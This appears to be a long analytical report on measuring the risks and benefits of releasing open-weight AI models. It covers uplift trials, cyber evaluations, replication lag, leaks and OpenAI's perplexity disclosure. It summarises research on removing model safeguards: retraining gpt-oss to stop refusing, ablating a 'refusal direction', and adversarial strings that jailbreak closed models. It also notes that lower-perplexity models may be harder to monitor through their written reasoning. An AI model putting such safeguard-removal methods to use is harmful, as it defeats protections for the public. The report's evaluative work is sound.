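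Even if nobody succeeds in a trial, the true success rate can be well above zero. Suppose 50 people try a task with a model's help and all fail. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. The true rate could therefore still be about 6%, and if 1,000 people later tried with the same help, nearly 60 might succeed. In general, a trial of n people with no successes rules out rates above about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 people.

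An eight-week laboratory trial with 23,500 people per group is impractical. Researchers can learn more from a small trial by measuring how far each participant progressed, as Active Site did, or by scoring the quality of the work. With scores, 63 people per group are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, while ten per group, as in Anthropic's trial, are enough only if the difference is about 1.25 standard deviations or more. Partial progress is indirect evidence, though, because someone who completes more steps may still get stuck at the last one.

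It also helps to decide before a trial how large an effect would matter. If a doubling of the success rate would justify withholding a model, a trial is reassuring only when its interval excludes a doubling. Active Site's interval runs up to 2.62, so its trial was inconclusive by that test, but it would be reassuring if only a tripling mattered. Critics and supporters of open weights can both cite the trial honestly if neither says how large an effect they think matters.

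Even a very precise uplift trial can't determine p, the chance of serious harm in the threshold inequality, because p also depends on how many people would try to cause harm. Suppose a model doubles each person's chance of carrying out a real attack from 0.1% to 0.2%. If ten people try, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 1% to 2%, so the release adds about one percentage point. If 100 people try, it rises from 9.5% to 18.1%, and the release adds about 8.6 points. The added risk is below the earlier example's 4% threshold with ten attackers but above it with 100. An uplift trial can't estimate the number of attackers, though intelligence agencies may have some idea of it.

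### Testing weights that anyone can change

A developer can test a hosted model in much the same form that people will use, but tests of open weights have to account for changes people may make later. Many developers of open models used to report how often the model refused harmful requests, which shows very little about what a determined person could do with it.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that developers should take precautions at a lower level of ability for open models than for hosted ones, because the owner's control over a hosted model removes some of the risk. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has little reason to exaggerate their danger. Tse and colleagues also argue that a release doesn't help everyone equally. Running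 and retraining the largest models takes expensive hardware and expertise, which limits the most serious misuse mainly to well-resourced groups.

OpenAI tried to measure the worst case directly in its study of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined a technically skilled attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch. They then acted as that attacker and retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They compared this version with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of danger, and with open models from other developers.

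The altered gpt-oss model did worse than o3 overall. In biology it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and fell behind on the others. On a separate set of tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. OpenAI did not retrain the rival models in the same way, so these comparisons probably exaggerate what gpt-oss added. The paper describes the retraining only in general terms, and OpenAI did not release the altered weights. This is a reasonable compromise between letting others judge the method and giving attackers a model that is ready to use.

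The weak point is the line between acceptable and "High". METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR pointed out that o3 had passed the expert level on three of four biology tests. The assessment therefore relied heavily on the fourth, which asks about laboratory protocols, and an earlier version of that test had given models scores that were too high. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but did not publish them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3, but cannot check that o3 itself was below "High".

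METR also noted that the study left out the case where a biology company with more money than the imagined attacker retrains the model heavily for legitimate reasons and publishes the result, which others could then misuse. Nobody can test a model against everything its future users might do, so the worst case in any such study depends on the budget and level of skill it assumes.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models, then tried to train the models on it afterward. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this further training and lost little of their general ability. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering offers less protection against a user who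 can find the right documents.

OpenAI had less success when it roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training. The model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model without the reduction. The two results are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the relevant examples, while a model can still learn a fact from half of them. Resistance measured in training steps can also sound stronger than it is, since thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A developer who relies on filtering should therefore report how much money and skill an attacker would need to undo it.

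Few developers publish tests of this kind. According to *Open Technical Problems*, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it for harmful uses as a test before release. A wider RAND survey, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the survey's criteria for evaluating open models, and most met none.

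The count undermines a common defence of open weights, that experience has shown the marginal risk to be small, because nobody has published the measurement that would show this for most of these models. That doesn't mean the 36 families are dangerous. Some may be too weak to worry about, and a developer may have run tests without publishing them. Stephen Casper worked on both the RAND review and *Deep Ignorance*, so the field's critics are not entirely independent of one another.

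### How quickly negative findings expire

In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months designing and building. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed.

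Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, typically taking 15.4 hours and costing $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, typically taking 42.6 hours and costing $429. The institute's chief executive said that they had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence of a high success rate despite the small sample, because a true rate below 78% would produce that result less than one time in 20.

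The test had no security team trying to stop the model, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that public users face. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a hosted model would do against a well-defended company. These conditions matter less for comparing the models with one another, and testing without safeguards is the right way to assess an open-weight release.

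GPT-5.6 became open to the public only in July. Anyone who tested it that month and concluded that AI could not break into a well-secured network would have been wrong by November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. The finding may still be true of GPT-5.6 Sol, but policymakers usually want a conclusion about AI in general, and that conclusion no longer held.

Other measurements show the same pace. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier network attack, in three of ten attempts. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that success on its easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on its hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, but negative results like this now need a date because they can quickly become outdated.

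AISI also tracks the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. If a dangerous task were four times as long as today's models can handle, they would reach it in 16 months at the slower rate and in a little over nine at the faster one. Newer models have since improved faster than either estimate predicted.

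Trials with people take so long that some of their findings are out of date by the time they are published. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, so participants could use it for only about the last two weeks. The result is still a useful baseline for later trials, but it is weak evidence about a model released in December 2026.

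Negative results from automated tests can also understate the risk, because an attacker can run a model many more times than a tester does. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and would spend less than $17,000 at $168 per attempt. Failed attempts might alert the network's defenders, but a tester should still report the number of runs and the highest success rate consistent with the results. With no successes in ten runs, that rate is 26% at 95% confidence.

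People can do more with released weights over time, even though the weights themselves do not change, because users learn to get more out of a model and programmers build tools that let it search the web or run laboratory software. Hong and colleagues give both as reasons why their own estimate may not last. The test before release therefore has to allow for such improvements.

Findings of high marginal risk also go out of date. A model that would have given attackers a new ability in 2025 may add nothing once better models are free to download, and a restriction based on the old finding then has drawbacks but no benefit. It is therefore worth repeating quick automated tests whenever any developer makes a major release, and saving the slow trials with people for when those tests show a jump. A finding of high or low marginal risk should include the date of the test, the models it covered,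 and the result that would justify running it again.

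## Estimating how long withholding delays others

A restriction loses most of its value once other people have the same ability, so anyone who wants to justify one needs to estimate how long that will take. Delay is worth something even if nobody uses the time to prepare. If releasing a voice-cloning model would lead to 100 frauds a month, a four-month delay prevents 400. If banks also use those four months to halve the rate of fraud, they prevent another 50 a month for as long as the misuse continues, which adds up to more than 400 after eight months.

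### A simple model of replication

Suppose n other groups are working towards the same result, and each would find it after an average of T months. Suppose also that a group's chance of success in the next month is always the same, however long it has been trying. Waiting times of this kind are called exponential, and the chance that one group still has nothing after D months is e^(−D/T). If the groups work independently, the chance that none of them has the result is

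e^(−nD/T)

and the first success comes after T/n months on average. This puts a rough date on counterfactual possession. With five groups and a T of 20, the first arrives after four months on average, although each group alone would take nearly two years. The chance that nobody arrives within three months is 47%.

A developer who withholds a result for D months before publishing it delays others by less than D months on average, because someone else may find the result before then. The average delay is (T/n) × (1 − e^(−nD/T)).

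| Months withheld | Chance that nobody else has it by then | Average delay gained, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 2.1 |
| 6 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 12 | 5% | 3.8 |
| 24 | 0.25% | 4.0 |

In this example the second year of secrecy adds less than a week.

The assumption of independence is the most likely to fail, for the same reasons as in the unilateralist's curse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute has recorded came in a single month, April 2026, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The same two companies also discovered cryptographic weaknesses separately, which looks like another case of rivals reaching similar results at about the same time.

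Dependence between the groups can make the delay longer or shorter than the formula predicts. If all five would succeed at the same moment, they count as one group, and the chance that nobody succeeds within three months rises to 86%. But something they share, such as a new generation of chips, can also make a problem easy for all of them. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a T of 5, or hard, with a T of 35. The average delay is still four months, but the chance that nobody succeeds within three months falls to 35%. If nobody has succeeded by then, the developer can be 93% sure that the problem is hard and can expect about six and a half more months. The developer can only infer this if rivals announce what they find, which companies with unreleased models often don't do.

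A constant chance of success is also unrealistic for anything that needs a long training run, because nobody finishes one in the first week. If each group needs at least two months of work and then an average of 18 more, the chance that none succeeds within three months is 76%. The groups also differ in ability. One rival with a T of 5 shortens the delay as much as four rivals with a T of 20, so studying the strongest competitor is more useful than counting the weak ones.

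### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Nobody can observe n and T for an unpublished result. The closest available measurement is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Researchers take the best open model on a given day and find when the best closed model was at the same level.

Epoch AI did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and averaged the results. Because the scores are uncertain, it counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. This rule is lenient towards open models and gave the four-month average mentioned earlier. The average would have been six months if the open model had needed the higher score. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

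More recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open and closed models using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a trend line from Artificial Analysis's main index that projected the lag would reach zero on 3 December, but had little confidence in it. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period.

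Estimated lags are longer on tests that developers cannot see in advance. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about level with American models released two months before. On CAISI's own set, which included non-public tests, it was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not pick ones that made a Chinese model look weak. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar difference, with lags of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models probably tune them more aggressively to the public tests.

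Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of public tests for all models, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. Once the best closed models score close to 100% on an old test, an open model can match them on it while remaining well behind on newer tasks.

AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, was four months behind on short cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks. The cyber lag of six to seven months mentioned earlier is for its successor, GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some scores come from only a few tests. It is unclear whether cyber ability spreads faster or more slowly than general ability. Epoch AI's cyber lag is longer than its general one, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and only four in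 cyber.

A wide gap in test scores does not necessarily mean that other developers will take long to catch up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes joint tests by AISI and CAISI in July 2026, in which models had to build working attacks from known flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 weeks later, in August, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it could build complete attacks on its own. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they used different tests, but their finding suggests that the July gap did not amount to a long head start.

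The 2026 estimates range from about three to ten months, so they offer little support for a plan that needs a longer delay. They are only a rough guide to what withholding achieves. The count starts when a closed model goes on sale, although its developer may have had it for months, and ends when someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, although a rival may already have had the same ability in private. The open developers could also query the closed model throughout. They would probably take longer to match a model kept entirely internal, because they would have less to work from.

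### Ideas, recipes and weights

The best-documented reproduction of an undisclosed method involves OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in September 2024. The model worked through a problem in a long chain of written steps before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results, but it did not publish the details and hid the written steps from users. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. R1 lagged o1 by 130 days, by Raschka's method. DeepSeek had shown a preview ten weeks after o1's release, and Moonshot described a similar method in the same week that R1 came out.

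The 130-day gap does not measure how long a group starting from nothing would need, because DeepSeek had published relevant work on reinforcement learning in February 2024, months before o1 appeared. The gap may also understate the practical delay. Cloutier and colleagues write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", which is surely an exaggeration, and they see real competition from open models only in the summer of 2026.

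Within a week of DeepSeek publishing its training method for R1, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the central effect for about $30, by training a small model to check and revise its own working in a number puzzle. Rebuilding R1 itself would have taken far more computation, as well as training data that DeepSeek had not released, but few people needed to try because the weights were free to download.

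Withholding an idea, a recipe or a set of weights delays others by different amounts of time because each helps different people. Withholding an idea may delay a capable rival only until it gets a hint. Withholding a recipe delays rivals for as long as they need to work out the details, which took about four months in the case of reasoning. Withholding weights delays people until someone who can train a similar model publishes one. The three-to-ten-month estimates apply most directly to weights, so they are the wrong evidence for withholding an idea.

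### Leaks

These estimates assume that the secret does not leak. In the model, a leak has the same effect as one more competing group. If a leak would take ten months on average, the expected delay in the example falls from four months to 2.9.

Leaks through people who change jobs are the hardest to stop. California, home to most of the large American AI companies, generally does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A departing researcher must leave documents behind but still remembers which approaches failed. Some are also accused of taking documents. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files while preparing to join OpenAI. Nobody has published a measurement of how much these moves shorten a company's lead.

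Theft is also hard to count, and the known cases are a minimum, because a careful thief leaves no trace and a victim may stay silent. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was secretly working with companies in China. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had taken details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messaging system in 2023, and that the company had not told the public.

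Others can also learn part of a company's secret through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In early 2025 a team led from Stanford used only 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model to teach an existing open model to reason, which suggests why OpenAI had hidden o1's written steps. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the rival models improved.

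Distillation can copy only what the stronger model outputs. The Decoder suggests that this limit may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at building attacks. The two institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, whereas a company copying the public versions would have met refusals. If this is right, safeguards on a hosted model also slow the spread of the abilities they cover, though judging by GLM-5.3, they did not slow it for long.

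### Does announcing a result give it away?

Once a result is announced, other research groups no longer have to allow for the possibility that the problem has no solution. They can commit more money to it, and groups that had ignored it may join in. In the example, suppose an announcement halves T to 10 months and raises the number of groups from five to eight. The average delay falls from 4 months to 1.25, and the chance that the delay lasts at least three months falls from 47% to 9%. A developer who announces a result but withholds the method would then delay others much less than it seems.

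The evidence that announcements have effects this large is suggestive at best. The Navier–Stokes rumour coincided with a much stronger model at OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed the general approach behind o1 as well as the result, so the speed with which R1 followed doesn't show how much it helped just to know that reasoning training worked. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, too soon for news of one to have prompted the other. Announcements probably help rivals most when doubt was the main obstacle and the search takes few resources, and least when a rival lacks chips or data.

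Partial disclosure can reveal far more than its author intends, as software patches show. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, took security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users and gave them to the model GLM-5.3. With $1,000 of computation, the model worked backwards from the fixes to attacks on six recent versions of the browser.

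### Using the time

Critics of withholding say that developers often waste the delay, and that secrecy hides the problem from the people who would have to fix it. For example, a bank cannot prepare for a kind of fraud it has never heard of. Both objections are strongest when a developer says nothing and sets no date for publication.

The limited release of Mythos Preview is a partial answer. Anthropic announced in April 2026 what the model could do, but gave access only to trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. The delay was clearly useful, but it may have been too short, since flaws must also be repaired and the repairs delivered, and the Firefox experiment exploited the wait between those two steps. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes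 a rush of critical flaws in October that put emergency responders under strain. He reads the strain as a sign that people are doing the repair work, which he expects to take a long time.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A developer can use this to justify a limited delay by writing down what defensive work the delay is for, who will do it, and when publication will follow, and then comparing that schedule with the likely lag. In the five-group example, work that takes two months has a 61% chance of being finished before anyone else has the result, and work that takes six months has a 22% chance. After about 2.8 months, another group more likely than not has the result. From then on, the developer should need a strong reason to keep defenders uninformed, such as evidence that the work is nearly complete.

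For some findings no such schedule is possible. Suppose two laboratories could repeat a dangerous experiment on a virus, each after an average of ten years, and a vaccine would also take ten years. Secrecy would delay the danger by five years on average, with only a 14% chance of lasting until the vaccine was ready. Five years without the danger may be reason enough to withhold the method, but then the developer should give that as the reason and not promise a defence that will probably come too late.

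## Measuring what disclosure is good for

A delay that holds back attackers also holds back people who would put the same knowledge to good use. Defenders of openness often describe that loss in general terms, while asking for figures from anyone who says a release is dangerous. Evaluators should examine a claimed benefit the same way as a claimed risk, by asking how large it is, who receives it, and whether it would have happened anyway.

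### Mice and genes

The best causal evidence about openness comes from biology. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements that limited how far patent holders could restrict academics who used certain genetically engineered mice. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, treated the agreements as a natural experiment. They linked each type of mouse to a scientific paper and compared later research on mice the agreements covered with research on mice they did not.

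The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose papers using the covered mice rise from 10 a year to 15, while papers using other mice rise from 10 to 12. The method attributes three of the five extra papers to the agreements, assuming that papers using the covered mice would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest.

Murray and colleagues found a significant increase in later research, mainly in more varied directions. New researchers entered the field, and scientists did not create fewer new types of mice. The last result matters because the usual defence of restrictions is that people will invent less without them.

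Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured a similar effect. The public Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, were sequencing human genes at the same time. When Celera sequenced a gene first, it held the gene as intellectual property for up to two years, until the public project sequenced it again and anyone could use it. Williams compared these genes with genes that Celera had never held and found that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%. The gap appeared across a range of statistical specifications, which is some evidence against the possibility that Celera had happened to sequence less promising genes. It also persisted after the restrictions ended.

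Neither figure carries over directly to AI. Both studies concern property rights, and the scientists knew about the mice and genes they were not free to use. Outsiders may not know that a secret training method exists, so secrecy could do more damage than a patent. But a gene has no substitute, whereas a researcher who cannot get one AI model can often use another. Restrictions on AI also tend to matter for less time, since open-weight models now catch up with closed ones in roughly three to ten months.

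The finding about incentives is the hardest to transfer. Academics who engineer mice want papers and reputations, while a company that spends billions of dollars on training expects to sell the result. Williams measured what happened after genes had been sequenced, so her estimate leaves out any sequencing that Celera did only because it hoped to profit. On an evidence scale like medicine's, natural experiments with comparison groups this good would start at moderate, but they are indirect evidence about AI, so the rating should drop to low. They give fair reason to expect that openness increases later research, but they don't justify writing "20 to 30%" into a policy on model weights.

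### Research that used open weights

Some safety research is impossible through a company's website or API because it requires reading or changing the numbers inside a model. Andy Arditi and colleagues did this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They recorded the internal activity of 13 open-weight chat models on harmful and harmless requests, and found that the difference lay mostly along one mathematical direction. Removing that direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

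Researchers learned from the result how shallow the safeguards were, but anyone with open weights also gained a cheap way to remove them. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to search for strings of characters that would make a chatbot comply with forbidden requests, and some of the strings also worked on closed models. The developers of those closed models learned of a weakness they had not fixed, and so did the public. Findings like these should count as both benefits and risks of disclosure.

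These studies needed open weights mainly because outsiders carried them out. Anthropic's staff publish similar research on the internals of Claude, whose weights are closed. Open weights therefore let people who don't work for the developer do this research and publish the results, including embarrassing ones. This benefit is real, but smaller than making the research possible at all.

Researchers also usually need an open model, but not a particular one. If a developer had kept one of those 13 models closed, the team could still have used the other 12. A new release helps research most when it has abilities that no earlier open model had, which is also when it is likely to add the most risk.

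An economist could test this with the design that Murray and colleagues used, by comparing a model that its developer first sold through an API and later released as open weights with similar models that stayed closed. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of a Grok model that it had offered as a closed product the year before, but better models were already free to download, so few researchers had a reason to switch. The test would be much more useful if a developer released a model while it was still among the best.

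### Mistakes that outsiders found

Publishing data lets outsiders check it. Stability AI used LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of captioned images, to train Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the non-profit that built the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

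Nobody outside the companies could have done the same check on a private dataset. So a count of known errors makes open projects look worse than closed ones, though the reason may just be that more people have inspected the open ones.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) likewise recalculated METR's "time horizons", using 228 tasks, 26 AI systems and a more flexible statistical method. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Among tasks that took people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

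A second reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), tested how the results change if the human times are uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less robust, and taking account of people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that could change the doubling time, but the author could not test this without more data from METR. The public data therefore let an outsider confirm the doubling time, which is the claim policymakers cite most, cast doubt on the horizon estimates, and identify exactly which unpublished data would settle the question of bias.

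### Peer review of DeepSeek-R1

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 in September 2025. Large language models had rarely been peer reviewed, because developers usually announce them in technical reports that are not independently reviewed. Eight specialists reviewed the paper, and *Nature* published their comments with DeepSeek's replies. During the review, DeepSeek added details about its training data and safety. The company also disclosed that the reasoning stage of training had cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model, and denied that it had deliberately trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

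DeepSeek had already released R1's weights and a preprint in January, and other groups had reproduced the central effect within days, so peer review does not deserve credit for everything that followed. The review added the extra detail, the referees' criticisms and a public record of both. The referees could try the model themselves but could not retrain it or inspect all of its data, so they mostly had to rely on DeepSeek's word on the question of OpenAI's outputs.

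Eight months is also a long time in this field. Peer review is better suited to checking claims that people will rely on for years, such as how a training method works, than to deciding whether a model is safe to release next week.

### OpenAI publishes a measure of its progress

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published previously undisclosed log-perplexity figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The case is useful for examining what a disclosure achieves because OpenAI gave its reasons and outsiders reacted within days.

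Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

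log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 10%, 50% and 20%, its log-perplexity would be (2.30 + 0.69 + 1.61) / 3, or about 1.53. Its perplexity, for which lower is better, would be e raised to that power, or about 4.6. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured how well its base models predicted a fixed set of code from its own programs. Base models have finished pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which METR published two days later, fitted two joined straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about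 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

A fall of 0.022 raises the probability a model typically assigns to the correct token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%. At these rates, OpenAI's models improved more in the nine months after the break than in the whole period before it. The multiple of seven is uncertain, and METR now puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

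In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wanted developers to compare their progress on this measure and use it in shared safety standards. Companies could adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. That would be an if-then commitment, and it can't work while every company keeps its figures secret. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

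Anthropic had recently made the opposite judgement about similar material. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers had to take them largely on trust, while anyone could refit OpenAI's 13 points.

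### Objections to the measure

The most serious objection is that log-perplexity does not reflect training done after pretraining. Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, which can teach it to reason through problems and write working programs. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same log-perplexity but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differed little in log-perplexity, though they came almost three years apart.

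Open weights allowed outsiders to test how much this matters. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and compared it with the reasoning models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the usual progress would continue under a cap on perplexity (95% interval 35% to 75%).

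A cap would therefore roughly halve the speed of progress if closed models behave like open ones and companies do not change their plans. The second condition is doubtful. In a reply titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss (another name for log-perplexity) an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as a limit. One drawback is that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. They could also spend the time under a cap finding better training methods.

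Comparing companies is difficult too. Two models may divide the same text into different tokens, which changes the per-token average even if they predict the text equally well. OpenAI changed how it divides text with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Ivanov's analysis did correct for it, so companies could solve the problem by all using the same correction. A company could also manipulate the score. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be very capable.

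OpenAI admits that its test set was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Recent models may also train on more code, in which case a test made of code would exaggerate their progress. Ivanov got much the same result with code, web text and a mixture of other material, which is some reassurance about the measure in general but can't rule out a fault in OpenAI's private test set. To check that, OpenAI would have to publish results on several kinds of text or let an outside group run the test.

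### What outsiders learned

Before 22 November, people outside OpenAI could see that its products were improving but had to guess how much of the improvement came from pretraining. The figures indicate that pretraining contributed little from 2023 to late 2025, except in the unusually large GPT-4.5, and then began to contribute a great deal. They also include an internal model that is ahead of anything OpenAI has released. Cotra and colleagues left this model out of their fit, so the acceleration does not depend on it.

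The cause of the break is still disputed. It could be an early sign of AI speeding up AI research, the most worrying explanation. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues instead, in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, supports this explanation because it scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. Some of the later gain therefore looks like OpenAI catching up to a level it had already reached. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

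The broader capability indexes kept by Epoch AI and METR show no matching break. Techkoll describes a hypothesis from a METR research note of 5 December that could explain this: models also differ in how well they use a long written answer, and progress in that skill can raise test scores while log-perplexity hardly changes. Inferring from the graph alone that AI in general was progressing seven times as fast would have been wrong, or at least would have gone far beyond the evidence.

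The disclosure prompted Anthropic to publish its own loss curve on 4 December, with Kaplan writing that he was "responding in kind". METR interprets the curve as showing that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels can't be compared. A day later, draganover (2026) used the two releases in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* to argue that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. If so, lowering perplexity also makes models harder to monitor, which matters for any safety standard based on it.

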